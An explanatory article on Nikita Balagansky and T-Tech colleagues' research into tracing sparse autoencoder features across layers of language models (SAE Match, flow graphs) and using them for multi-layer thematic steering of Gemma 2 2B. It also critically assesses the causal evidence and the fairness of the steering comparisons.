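# Nikita Balagansky's work on multi-layer steering of language models through SAE feature flows

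## Features, layers and the claim about steering

Nikita Balagansky is a machine-learning researcher at the Russian company T-Tech and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology who studies how large language models represent concepts internally. With T-Tech colleagues Daniil Laptev, Yaroslav Aksenov and Daniil Gavrilov, Balagansky developed a way to follow a concept from layer to layer inside a model and then act on it at many layers at once to change the topic of the generated text. The main account of the method is *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), with Laptev as first author and Balagansky as corresponding author. The team posted a preprint in February 2025, and the paper appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

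### Layers, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, the small open model from Google that the team used for its steering experiments, has 26 layers and a vector of 2,304 numbers. Every layer contains two modules. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector by itself. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, write the passage through layer $l$ as

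$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

where $F_l$ stands for the two modules together. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. Because the layers only add to it, whatever layer 5 writes is still there at layer 6 unless some module cancels it.

A common working hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions, called features, in this space. A model seems to represent far more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and a single coordinate of the vector usually mixes several unrelated concepts.

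A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the mixing. It has two halves:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a much longer list $z$ with one entry per feature, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from that list. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder direction of one feature, the vector the SAE adds to its reconstruction when that feature is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so most entries of $z$ are zero for any given token.

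The function $\sigma$ determines which entries are kept and which are set to zero. The SAEs in this work use JumpReLU, $\sigma(u) = u \cdot H(u - \theta)$, where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. A feature's raw value stays unchanged if it exceeds the feature's learned threshold $\theta$ and becomes zero otherwise.

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page in a public catalogue of SAE features, covers the SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 16,384 features. Gemma's prediction loss is 2.94 normally, 3.05 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the hidden state, and 12.44 when the hidden state is ablated. The reconstruction therefore keeps most of what the model needs, though it makes predictions slightly worse.

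Neuronpedia also gives each feature a short description, such as "terms related to weddings and marriage ceremonies". A second language model typically writes these labels after reading passages that activate the feature. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that such labels are based only on what activates the feature. They are guesses, sometimes poor ones, about what the model will write if someone increases the feature's activation by hand.

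### Steering, and why most people do it at one layer

Turning a feature up by hand is steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives the usual recipe, which is to add a scaled copy of the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model generates text:

$$h \leftarrow h + s \cdot v$$

Here $v$ is the decoder direction and $s$ the steering coefficient. A negative $s$ pushes the model away from the concept.

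Take a toy hidden state of three numbers, $h = (2, 1, 0)$, and a feature with direction $v = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. Suppose the encoder simply measures how far $h$ extends along $v$ (the dot product), with a threshold of 1. At the start that value is 0.6, so JumpReLU returns zero and the feature is off. Steering with $s = 5$ gives

$$(2, 1, 0) + 5 \cdot (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 4, 4)$$

and the value along $v$ is now 5.6, which is well above the threshold. The first coordinate has not moved. With $s = 50$ the result is $(2, 31, 40)$. It still contains the original 2, but the vector is about 23 times as long as before and points almost exactly along $v$. If that first coordinate carried the grammar of the sentence, later layers now have very little of it to work with.

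Real models behave in roughly this way. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. The match with the target type rose with the coefficient in all seven cases, but the score for fluency and format fell once the coefficient became large. The useful range also differs between features. *Look Before You Steer* measures a feature's steerability by the smallest coefficient that produces a fixed change in behaviour. A feature with many near neighbours among the decoder directions can reach that point at a much smaller coefficient than an isolated one. Ronge and colleagues repeated the best-known SAE steering experiments on the open model Llama 3.1. They got basic steering to work but found it sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context. Anyone who wants to steer a model therefore has to search for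 settings for each feature.

Researchers began by using a single layer partly because every layer needs its own SAE, and training SAEs takes a lot of compute. Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic, in its 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, trained SAEs of up to about 34 million features only on the middle of the model, to save compute and to avoid interference from other layers. Compute is now less of an obstacle for small open models, because Gemma Scope, a free collection released in 2024, includes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2. But in August 2026 Saadatinia and colleagues wrote that most SAE-based methods still assume that one layer is enough.

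Interference is the more serious reason. An edit at layer 6 changes the input of every later layer, so a second edit at layer 7 acts on activations that the first has already changed. If the directions agree and nothing cancels them, five pushes of size 2 add up to one push of size 10. If they disagree, they partly cancel and leave unwanted changes in other directions. Saadatinia and colleagues found that naive multi-layer methods consistently steered too strongly and made the output less fluent.

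Laptev and colleagues reason that suppressing a concept at one layer may take a large adjustment, which produces hidden states unlike those the model normally computes. Several small adjustments across layers, each to a feature that contributes to the unwanted one, might suppress the concept with less damage at any single point. Whether that works depends on choosing the right features at each layer, which requires knowing, for example, which feature at layer 12 corresponds to which feature at layer 13.

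### Matching features between layers: *Mechanistic Permutability*

Balagansky had already worked on that problem. At the time, Balagansky headed the LLM Foundations research group at T-Bank AI Research, the laboratory of a Russian bank (the 2024 preprint of the earlier paper gives the affiliation as T-Bank, the conference version as T-Tech). In an April 2025 statement (T-Bank, 2025), Balagansky explained the motive with the example of an AI assistant for children that starts to give false or rude answers. Balagansky said that such an assistant is hard to correct because existing methods do not show clearly where in the model the problem arose, and that the aim is to find and repair such faults without costly retraining.

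The earlier paper is by Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2025), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, and appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in April 2025. In their conference slides Balagansky and colleagues start from two hypotheses: most features stay the same as the residual stream moves through the model, and the same feature has the same direction at different layers. The obstacle is bookkeeping. Each layer's SAE numbers its features in an arbitrary order, so that feature 709 at layer 19 may reappear as feature 14,592 at layer 20. (This is a real pair from the paper, and both descriptions concern sports players and their statistics.)

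Their method, SAE Match, looks for the reordering $P$ of one layer's features that makes the two sets of SAE weights agree as closely as possible. For the decoder directions, which carry most of the useful information, this means minimising the sum of squared distances between matched directions. Since $\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a \cdot b$, and reordering doesn't change the sum of the squared lengths, this is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products between matched directions. This is a linear assignment problem, like giving each of $n$ workers exactly one of $n$ jobs, and standard solvers exist for it. The team calls the procedure "data-free" because it uses only the SAE weights and no text.

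One-to-one matching does not always pair a feature with its closest match. Suppose feature $a_1$ has dot products of 0.9 and 0.8 with $b_1$ and $b_2$, while $a_2$ has 0.85 and 0.1. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ gives the higher total (1.65, against 1.0 the other way), so $a_1$ is not paired with $b_1$, its closest match. One-to-one matching also gives every feature a partner, even a feature that is new at its layer.

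Hidden states grow in norm as they move through the model, and the JumpReLU thresholds grow with them, but the raw decoder directions do not reflect this. Balagansky's team therefore "folds" the thresholds into the weights. For each feature, they divide the encoder weights and bias by the threshold $\theta$, multiply the decoder direction by $\theta$, and set the new threshold to 1. A feature with $\theta = 4$ and activation 6 then has activation 1.5 and a decoder vector four times as long, so the SAE's output does not change. Distances between decoder vectors now take account of how strongly each feature typically fires.

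To check the matches, Balagansky and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare the Neuronpedia descriptions of matched features and label each pair as the same, possibly the same, or different. Each experiment used about 1,600 judgements, covering 100 chains of features across 16 layers. Folding improved the results. Matched features became gradually less similar in meaning as the layers got further apart, but the similarity stayed substantial for about five layers. When the team linked distant layers through matches between neighbouring layers, instead of matching them directly, the meaning stayed similar over short distances and then drifted.

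Before layer 10, almost no pairs of features counted as the same. In the preprint, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) suggested that early features respond to several unrelated things, of which the description covers only one. The conference version says that SAE Match fails to align similar features in the initial layers, and its main explanation is that the SAEs there differ widely in how many features are active at once. The average is 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, but stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24. Choosing SAEs with more even counts gave better matches. The number of active features also mattered in a separate test on layers 20 and 21, where matching was best at around 70 and noisier above 100.

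The layer-skipping test is a more practical check of whether the matches are good enough to replace a layer's computation. The team encoded the hidden state at layer $t$, reordered the features according to the match, and decoded them with the SAE of layer $t+1$, without running the layer in between. They used 100 samples each of web text, code and Wikipedia articles. From layer 10 onwards, the model's predictions became only slightly worse, with the smallest drop on web text and a larger one at the last layer on code. The conference version includes a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B.

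This test gives little reason to think that one feature produces the next. A simpler substitute, which passes layer $t$'s reconstruction forward without any matching, did about as well in the later layers and better in the early ones. Neighbouring hidden states are very similar, so almost any faithful copy of one can stand in for the next. The test does rule out gross matching errors, because a bad match would have scrambled the hidden state.

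### What the 2025 paper claims

*Mechanistic Permutability* acknowledges that some features have no one-to-one partner. The Feature Flow paper drops the one-to-one requirement. It compares decoder directions by cosine similarity, includes the MLP and attention outputs as possible sources of a feature, and joins the best matches across layers into a chain called the flow graph.

Laptev and colleagues promise "targeted thematic control in text generation" in their abstract and make more specific claims in the body of the paper. In the introduction they write that "flow graphs can improve the quality of model steering" by acting on several SAE features together. In the results they report that multi-layer intervention "outperforms single-layer steering of the initial feature set" and reduces "hyperparameter sensitivity". The initial feature set is the features the team picked by hand for a theme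 before building any flow graph. In the discussion they caution that the result of steering depends on the properties of the particular graph.

Three separate things have to be true for the whole claim to hold, and they can fail independently.

- **The links are real.** If a flow graph joins a feature at layer 6 to one at layer 7, the earlier feature should help to produce the later one. Similar directions are not enough to show this. The natural test is to delete the earlier feature and see whether the later one goes quiet.
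- **Steering many linked features works better than steering the initial set.** The comparison needs care, since a flow graph adds features, adds layers and (unless someone adjusts for it) adds total force. Any of those could produce an improvement. This part could also be true even if the links were not causal, because a collection of similar directions might steer well for no deeper reason than that they all point towards the theme.
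- **Control becomes less sensitive to settings.** Here the peak score matters less than the width of the range of layers and coefficients that give acceptable text. Given how much searching single-layer steering requires, this may be the most useful part of the claim in practice.

Laptev and colleagues also claim that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to control a language model's output with SAE features from different layers. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy had used SAE features for steering in 2024, but Laptev and colleagues note that this earlier approach needed data and had no multi-layer procedure.

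## How features are linked across layers, and whether the links are causal

### From three scores to a chain

A link starts from a target, which is one feature of the SAE on the residual stream after some layer. Its decoder direction $f$ has length 1, as do the decoder directions of all the other features, so the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Laptev and colleagues compare $f$ with every direction in three other dictionaries, which belong to the residual stream before the layer ($R$), the layer's MLP output ($M$) and its attention output ($A$). From each they keep the highest value:

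$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; f \cdot d_k^{(P)}, \qquad P \in \{R, M, A\}$$

Here $d_k^{(P)}$ is the $k$-th decoder direction in dictionary $P$. The feature with the highest value is the target's predecessor in that dictionary. Several targets may share a predecessor.

The comparison only makes sense if the SAEs describe the same space. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs do not, because their inputs are shorter vectors (2,048 numbers) from an earlier point in the attention module. The team therefore trained its own attention SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B.

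Together the three scores suggest where the target came from.

| Residual score | MLP and attention scores | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Translated: the feature already existed and passed through the layer |
| High | At least one high | Processed: a module changed an existing feature |
| Low | At least one high | Newborn: a module created the feature |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained by cosine similarity |

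The thresholds for "high" and "low" differ from layer to layer.

Laptev and colleagues build a flow graph by repeating the search one layer at a time. They find the best match at layer 23 for a feature at layer 24, then look for that match's own best match at layer 22, and so on back to the start of the model. They chain short steps because meanings change too much over many layers for a direct comparison to be reliable. They mostly search backwards, since a forward search is less useful for finding features that are new or have changed.

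### The particle-physics graph

The team's main example starts from feature 24/res/14548 (layer 24, residual stream, feature 14,548), which Neuronpedia describes as terms related to particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model. The chain's other end, at layer 0, is a feature for neglect or care in family relationships, which has no obvious connection with physics. Particle physics first appears in the descriptions at layer 4. From layer 7 to layer 16 they are about particle physics, often its measurements and experiments, and from layer 17 they move towards theory.

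Laptev and colleagues pick out two layers where an MLP feature seems to have changed the chain:

| Target | Best residual match | Best MLP match |
|---|---|---|
| 7/res/16335, particle-physics measurements | 0.30, dark matter detection | 0.82, datasets and classification |
| 17/res/8130, gauge bosons | 0.48, particle-physics experiments | 0.79, gauge theories |

They call both targets "processed". At layer 7 this seems to conflict with their own rule, under which a low residual score and a high MLP score indicate a newborn feature. The label would fit if the residual score of 0.30 counted as high at that layer. That score is above chance, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.08. But the squared cosine, which is the share of the target's squared length that lies along the match, is 9% for the residual match at layer 7 and 67% for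 the MLP match. At layer 17 the shares are 23% and 62%, so "processed" is easier to defend there.

If 7/res/16335 is newborn, the residual features that the graph lists for layers 0 to 6 are not its ancestors, and the chain should begin at layer 7. The procedure always returns a best match, however poor, so someone has to decide where a chain stops.

### Do linked features activate together?

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that features with identical decoder directions may never be active on the same input, and that features at right angles may always be active together. Suppose two SAEs each split a concept into one feature for questions and one for statements. All four features could share a direction, but the question feature of one SAE would never fire with the statement feature of the other. The proofs concern SAEs at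 the same place in a model, so they apply to links between layers only by analogy.

The problem also occurs in trained SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested matches with a cosine of at least 0.90 and found that 9% were causally inert in a well-trained SAE and up to 77% in a degraded one. The SAE feature in these inert matches never fired when the feature it was matched to was present. The tested matches were not between layers either, but they show why high-cosine matches need to be checked against real activations.

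Laptev and colleagues ran such a check on four datasets: general web text, short synthetic stories, mathematical text and Python code. They drew 250 samples from each and picked 5 random tokens per sample, for 5,000 tokens in all. For every residual feature active at one of those tokens, they checked which of its three predecessors were also active. That gives seven possible combinations, such as "From MLP" or "From RES & MLP", and an eighth group, "From nowhere", for features with no active predecessor.

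If cosine similarity predicts joint activation, the groups should have different scores. The team compared every pair of groups, separately for each layer and dataset, using a Mann-Whitney U test (which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other) and a strict cutoff of $p < 0.001$. Features in "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT" differ in whether the attention predecessor is active, and their attention scores differed in 100% of the tests. Their residual scores differed in 67% and their MLP scores in 72%. The scores clearly carry information about which predecessors are active. But groups can differ significantly and still overlap a lot, so these tests don't establish how reliable any single link is.

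"From nowhere" was the largest group. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some features activate sporadically or are matched incorrectly. A feature's group could also change from token to token. For instance, a feature that appeared in "From ATT" had a 0.45 probability of also appearing in "From RES & ATT". A flow graph is built from weights alone and has fixed links, so it cannot represent this dependence on context.

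The mix of groups changed with depth. In layers 0 to 5, many features were unexplained. The mix was fairly stable in layers 6 to 15, and from layer 16 more and more features came from the previous residual stream. The "From MLP" group peaked around layer 18 and then declined, which suggests that the last layers create few new features.

Laptev and colleagues repeated this analysis with Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and found a similar division into three stretches of layers. Attention predecessors were much more common than in Gemma, which led them to suspect that they had not trained their own attention SAEs well enough. The groups were also slightly harder to tell apart by their scores. They did not build flow graphs for Llama or steer it, so these results support only the general findings about where features come from.

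### Removing a predecessor

The paper's abstract calls the framework "causal", and the evidence for that word is a deletion experiment on Gemma 2 2B. To change a feature's strength at one token, Laptev and colleagues edit the hidden state as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h + (r - 1)\, a\, v$$

Here $v$ is the predecessor's decoder direction, $a$ its current activation and $r$ a rescaling coefficient. Setting $r = 0$ subtracts the whole contribution. The team then runs the rest of the layer and checks whether the target is still active. They took 35 web texts, 5 tokens from each, and up to 25 active features per token at layers 6, 12 and 18, or 13,106 features in total.

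They used two measures. Among targets that had an active predecessor to remove, the success rate is the share that switch off. The activation change is 1 minus the ratio of the new activation to the old one. Suppose a target has an activation of 8 and a threshold of 2. An MLP predecessor contributes 4 of the 8, a residual predecessor contributes 3, and the other 1 comes from elsewhere. Ignoring knock-on effects, removing the MLP predecessor leaves 4, so the target stays on and the activation change is 0.5. Removing both predecessors leaves 1, which is below the threshold, so the target switches off, its activation falls to 0, and the change is 1.

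The team compared four ways to choose what to remove.

| Method | What it removes | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | The most similar predecessor | The team's main method |
| Top 5 | The five most similar | Finds more active predecessors; about as successful as top 1 for MLP and attention predecessors |
| Random | One of the five most similar, at random | Far less successful than top 1 |
| Permutation | The one-to-one match | Weaker than cosine matching in a separate test on layers 14 and 15 |

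The random method is a demanding control because even the fifth-best match out of 16,384 is fairly similar to the target. Its poor results are good evidence that the exact ranking matters. The separate test measured how well matched features from layer 14 reconstruct the hidden state at layer 15. Plain cosine matching beat every variant of the permutation method, with or without folding.

Deleting an MLP predecessor succeeds partly because the layer adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, so removing a direction close to the target's will usually lower the target's activation. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, measure a related quantity by multiplying one layer's decoder weights by the next layer's encoder weights. They caution that the product shows a potential linear link and not an exact causal contribution,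 because it leaves out biases and which features are active on a given input. Their own method trains each layer's features to predict the next layer's, which avoids matching them after training. Unlike this product, the deletion experiment uses real activations, so it establishes that the predecessor was supporting the target on that token, though it doesn't explain why the MLP wrote that feature.

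Several results are less favourable to the flow graphs. When a target had more than one active predecessor, removing one of them had a smaller effect, and in most cases the team had to remove all of them to switch the target off. Even then, in many cases the target was as likely to stay active as to switch off. Laptev and colleagues take this as a sign that their method misses some causes, and they mention other tokens (whose information arrives through attention), other features and earlier layers as possible sources.

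After Laptev and colleagues removed an MLP predecessor, a target sometimes gained an attention predecessor in the same layer, even though attention runs before the MLP. They attributed this anomaly to sporadic behaviour. It was uncommon, but it suggests some noise in the grouping.

The success rate can't be used to estimate how many causes matching by cosine similarity misses, because it excludes every target in "From nowhere", the largest group in the co-activation test. Estimating that would require searching for causes without using cosine similarity, then checking how many of them could also be found with it.

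### Causes that cosine matching misses

In September 2026, Droste, Adriano and colleagues did this for MLP updates in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They looked for triples in which a feature in the residual stream before a layer and a feature in that layer's MLP output jointly predict a target in the residual stream after it. Their main run covered the step from layer 7 to layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and used 20 million tokens.

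They score each triple by how much the target's mean activation, when both the residual and MLP features are active, exceeds what their separate effects would predict. For example, if the target averages 1 overall, 2 when the residual feature is active, 3 when the MLP feature is active and 9 when both are, the excess is $9 - 2 - 3 + 1 = 5$. They divide this excess by the target's standard deviation. They then test candidates by removing the MLP feature at tokens where both features are active, and count an effect as strong if the target's mean activation changes by at least two standard deviations.

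Filtering out rare combinations left 262,735 triples, of which 38,125 (14.5%) had a strong effect. In 88.0% of the strong triples, both the residual feature and the MLP feature had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the target, and in 62.1% both were below 0.4.

The same data also partly support cosine matching. Of the 3,211 triples with an MLP-to-target cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, nearly five times the overall rate. Droste and colleagues read this as confirming what Laptev and colleagues had found. So links with a high cosine are mostly right, at least among features that occur together often enough to pass the filters. But cosine matching misses most of the strong triples, since only about 12% of them had a high cosine on either side.

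One reason is that a feature can matter without resembling what it helps to produce. When Droste and colleagues removed residual features and measured the MLP features instead, 91.9% of the 4,096 top-ranked pairs showed a strong effect. The residual feature seems to act as a condition for the MLP's output, and a condition need not point in the same direction as the result. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues had already reported that some features behave roughly like logical combinations of earlier ones. If a feature fires only when two others are both present, a single best match will leave out at least one of them.

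The 88.0% figure somewhat overstates the problem for flow graphs. It counts triples, so the same MLP feature and target can appear many times with different residual features. Flow graphs also have no general cutoff of 0.7. They take the best match, and the particle-physics graph includes MLP matches down to 0.25, so some of the "missed" transitions could still appear in a graph. The figure also counts strong effects in either direction, including cases where removing a feature makes the target more active, and a search for the highest cosine isn't designed to find features that suppress the target.

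The result was weaker in a larger model. For layers 21 to 22 of Gemma-3-4B, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, of which 12,139 had strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of those and below 0.4 in 18.9%. The 30,000 triples with the highest MLP-to-target cosines included 68.2% of the strong ones, while the 30,000 with the highest residual-to-target cosines included only 13.8%. Matching to the MLP may therefore work considerably better in Gemma models than the Pythia figures suggest, but the evidence is limited to a partial test of one layer.

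Droste and colleagues did not steer either model or study attention. The implications of their results for steering depend on whether the goal is to add a theme or remove one. Mostly correct links may be enough to add a theme, because each correct link supplies another direction to push along, and missing a cause only means having one direction fewer. Removing a theme is harder because any cause outside the graph can bring it back after the edit. This problem had already appeared in the deletion experiment on Gemma 2 2B, where targets stayed active without any of their known predecessors.

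### Matching over many layers

Flow graphs span up to 26 layers, so errors in individual links can add up. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compared cosine matching with a method that uses activations. They represented each feature by the 500 tokens that activate it most, weighted by activation strength. To compare features from two layers, they took the hidden states of both sets of tokens at the same layer and computed the smallest total weighted distance needed to move one set onto the other (the optimal-transport distance). A language model then described the matched features and judged whether they had similar meanings.

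The results for SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, with 100 target features in each comparison, were as follows.

| Layers matched | Optimal transport | Cosine, direct | Cosine, chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | n/a |
| 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 5.4% |

For neighbouring layers, cosine matching is about as good as the method that needs more computation (the confidence intervals overlap). Over longer distances every method does badly, and chaining matches from layer to layer does worst. If each step keeps the meaning 66.2% of the time and one failed step makes the whole chain fail, six steps should succeed about 8% of the time. This is close to the 7.8% that Cao and colleagues measured between layers 5 and 11. The same calculation gives 1% for eleven steps, below the measured 5.4%, so chains must sometimes recover the meaning after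 a failed step.

Flow graphs are meant to follow a feature as it changes, so a change of meaning isn't necessarily a mistake, and the judge rated only similarity of meaning, not causation. But direct matching found a feature with a similar meaning more than twice as often as chaining did, so the chains often moved away from a theme even though the distant layer had a better match. Cao and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B, where cosine matching did much worse even between neighbouring layers (20.4% against 58.6%). However, they used SAEs on MLP outputs there, and flow graphs don't link one layer's MLP output directly to the next layer's.

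The safest matches to steer are those within a few layers of the starting feature. Matches further away need a separate check that they still concern the theme.

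## The steering experiments and the comparison with single-layer steering

Laptev and colleagues ran two kinds of steering experiment on Gemma 2 2B. In one they suppressed a theme that the prompt invited, and in the other they promoted themes that the prompt did not mention. The promotion features and the scoring method came from *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024). GPT-4o mini gives each generated text a behavioral score for how strongly the theme is present and a coherence score for grammar and clarity. The two scores are multiplied, so a text scores low if it is unreadable or lacks the theme.

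### Suppressing a theme

The theme was "Scientific concepts and entities", which covers black holes, quantum mechanics and similar topics. Gemma continued the prompt "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is" for up to 96 tokens. Sampling was fairly random (temperature 1.27), so repeated runs gave different texts.

The team picked ten starting features by hand from Neuronpedia's descriptions, at layers ranging from 3 to 24. They include one for quantum concepts at layer 21 and the layer-24 particle-physics feature whose graph appears above. The team built flow graphs from these features over all 26 layers and kept the linked features whose descriptions matched the theme. Matching decoder directions requires no text, but this selection depended on human judgement and on labels generated from text.

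To weaken the features, Laptev and colleagues used the rescaling formula from the deletion experiment, extended to several features at once:

$$h \leftarrow h + (r-1)(a \cdot V^\top)$$

The columns of $V$ are now the decoder directions of all the chosen features, and the entries of $a$ are their activations. Setting $r = 0$ still removes the features' contributions, and a negative $r$ reverses them. If a feature has an activation of 5, $r = -1$ subtracts 10 units along its direction, which changes its contribution from 5 to -5.

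The edit is proportional to the activation, so it does not change tokens on which none of the features is active. This also limits cumulative steering. If the edit at layer 6 keeps the linked feature at layer 7 inactive, then $a = 0$ there and the second edit does nothing, however extreme $r$ is.

The suppression score is

$$(1 - \text{Behavioral}) \times \text{Coherence}$$

with both ratings, which the judge gives from 0 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A clear text about quantum gravity, rated 0.8 on both, scores 0.16. If steering lowers the theme to 0.2 and leaves the grammar alone, the score rises to 0.64. Removing the theme completely but reducing coherence to 0.2 gives only 0.2.

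The team compared three interventions: steering the initial feature set, per-layer steering of the flow-graph features at one layer, and cumulative steering of the flow-graph features up to a given layer. Both flow-graph methods beat the initial set across the values of $r$ they tried, and cumulative steering beat per-layer steering. As $r$ grew, per-layer steering worked better and its best layer moved earlier in the model. At smaller values, the effect was spread over many layers.

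The last result does not fit the formula. If $r = 0$ means removal, then raising $r$ towards 1 weakens the edit, and raising it beyond 1 strengthens the theme, so a "larger r" should make suppression worse. Most likely, the results section uses $r$ for the size of the subtraction or for the magnitude of a negative coefficient. If so, stronger edits work best when they come earlier. Anyone reproducing the experiment would first need to settle which convention applies, because the two give opposite interventions.

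The improvement may also have a less interesting explanation, because the judge checks whether the text is grammatical and discusses scientific concepts, but not whether it sensibly continues the prompt. Any disturbance that moves Gemma to another subject without breaking its grammar earns a high score. Laptev and colleagues could have ruled this out by suppressing an equal number of unrelated features active on the same tokens, but they report no such control. With only one theme and one prompt, it is also hard to tell how far the result would apply to other subjects.

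### Promoting a theme

To test promotion, the team used four features from layer 12: anger and frustration, mental health issues, weddings and marriage, and religion and God. Gemma generated up to 36 tokens from the prompt "I think". The team added a fixed multiple of each decoder direction at every token, whether or not the feature was already active, so promotion lacks the built-in limit that suppression has.

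The flow graphs ran forwards and backwards from layer 12. The team cut each graph where the cosine similarity between neighbouring residual features fell below 0.5, and dropped MLP and attention features with a similarity below 0.15. It also folded typical activation levels into the directions, as in SAE Match, so that features with higher thresholds were steered more strongly.

Adding every feature in a graph at full strength could easily overwhelm the model. Laptev and colleagues therefore tried three rules for the strength $s'$ at layer $l$, given an initial coefficient $s$:

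- Constant: $s' = s$.
- Exponential: $s' = s\,e^{\alpha l}$, with $\alpha = -0.05$.
- Linear: $s'$ falls in equal steps from $s$ at the first layer of the graph to 1 at the last.

They chose the settings after reading a small batch of test completions. The following figures are for an imaginary graph with one feature at each layer from 9 to 15 and $s = 8$.

| Rule | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Sum over seven layers |
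|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 56.0 |
| Exponential | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 30.9 |
| Linear | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 31.5 |

Even the two decreasing rules add roughly four times as much in total as steering a single layer at strength 8. The exponential rule reduces strength with distance from the start of the model rather than from the start of the graph, so the strength is already reduced at the first steered layer.

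Cumulative steering usually strengthened the theme more than per-layer steering did, but it could make the text worse. One would expect this trade-off from pushing harder in roughly the same direction, and increasing a single feature's coefficient produces it too. The suppression result was stronger, because there the cumulative method also had the better combined score.

The best layer was sometimes not layer 12. The charts for anger and religion include that layer, but those for weddings and mental health cover only layers 9, 15, 21 and 24, so they show which parts of the graph worked but not how the original feature performed by itself.

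The judge's instructions were also broad. A text could score highly if it had any explainable connection with the theme, so Latin or Roman architecture, for example, should count towards the history of Rome. Chalnev and colleagues had used a narrower test for their wedding task, which was whether the text discussed a wedding. A broad criterion suits flow graphs because they include features with neighbouring meanings further from the starting layer. Steering with the religion feature, for instance, could make the output resemble biblical text, and Laptev and colleagues found related features at earlier layers of its graph. A reader who wanted a discussion of religion might not count biblical-sounding text as a success.

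### The "Research methodology" test

In a smaller experiment, the team combined many flow graphs to try to make Gemma write about research methods and experimentation, using the physics prompt from the suppression experiment. They started with ten features: one at layer 12, one at layer 16, two at layer 18 and six at layers 23 to 25. They then built flow graphs from these features and selected parts of the graphs by hand.

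Layer 5 gave the best result, although none of the initial features is in that layer. This is the most direct sign that a flow graph can help find a useful layer to steer that a search through feature descriptions missed. Laptev and colleagues caution that they did not tune the settings properly and that another conclusion is possible.

Their settings show how much this matters. For per-layer steering they used $s = 8$ and $\alpha = -0.05$. Assuming one feature per layer, the strength at layer 5 is

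$$8e^{-0.25} \approx 6.2$$

but at layer 24, where four of the initial features lie, it is only about 2.4. Part of layer 5's advantage could therefore come from a push more than twice as strong. Folding may offset some of the difference, because thresholds tend to grow with depth, and layers with more selected features also received more pushes.

For cumulative steering they used $s = 3$ and $\alpha = -0.25$. The strengths at layers 0 to 5 add up to

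$$3\,(1 + e^{-0.25} + e^{-0.5} + \dots + e^{-1.25}) \approx 10.5$$

This is about 70% more than the single push at layer 5 if the directions are equally long and point the same way. Continuing to layer 25 would bring the sum to only 13.5, so more than three quarters of the total comes from the first six layers. The schedule is therefore a weak test of whether steering the middle and late layers adds anything.

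### How fair the comparison was

The suppression baseline, which Laptev and colleagues describe as "single-layer steering of the initial feature set", uses ten features spread from layer 3 to layer 24. If the team edited all ten in the same run, the baseline was already a multi-layer intervention. The per-layer result would then stand out, because editing the graph's features at one well-chosen layer beat editing ten features across most of the model. That would support flow graphs as a way to find features, but it would not show that editing more layers helps. If the team instead edited the initial features one layer at a time, each baseline run changed only a few features, while the flow-graph methods could change many more.

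The difference in the number of features could be large. Ten graphs with one residual feature at each of 26 layers have up to 260 residual features, plus MLP and attention features, before the team removed duplicates and irrelevant ones. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using more features from the benefit of using linked ones. Adding the same number of features from Neuronpedia, chosen by their descriptions alone, would have separated the two.

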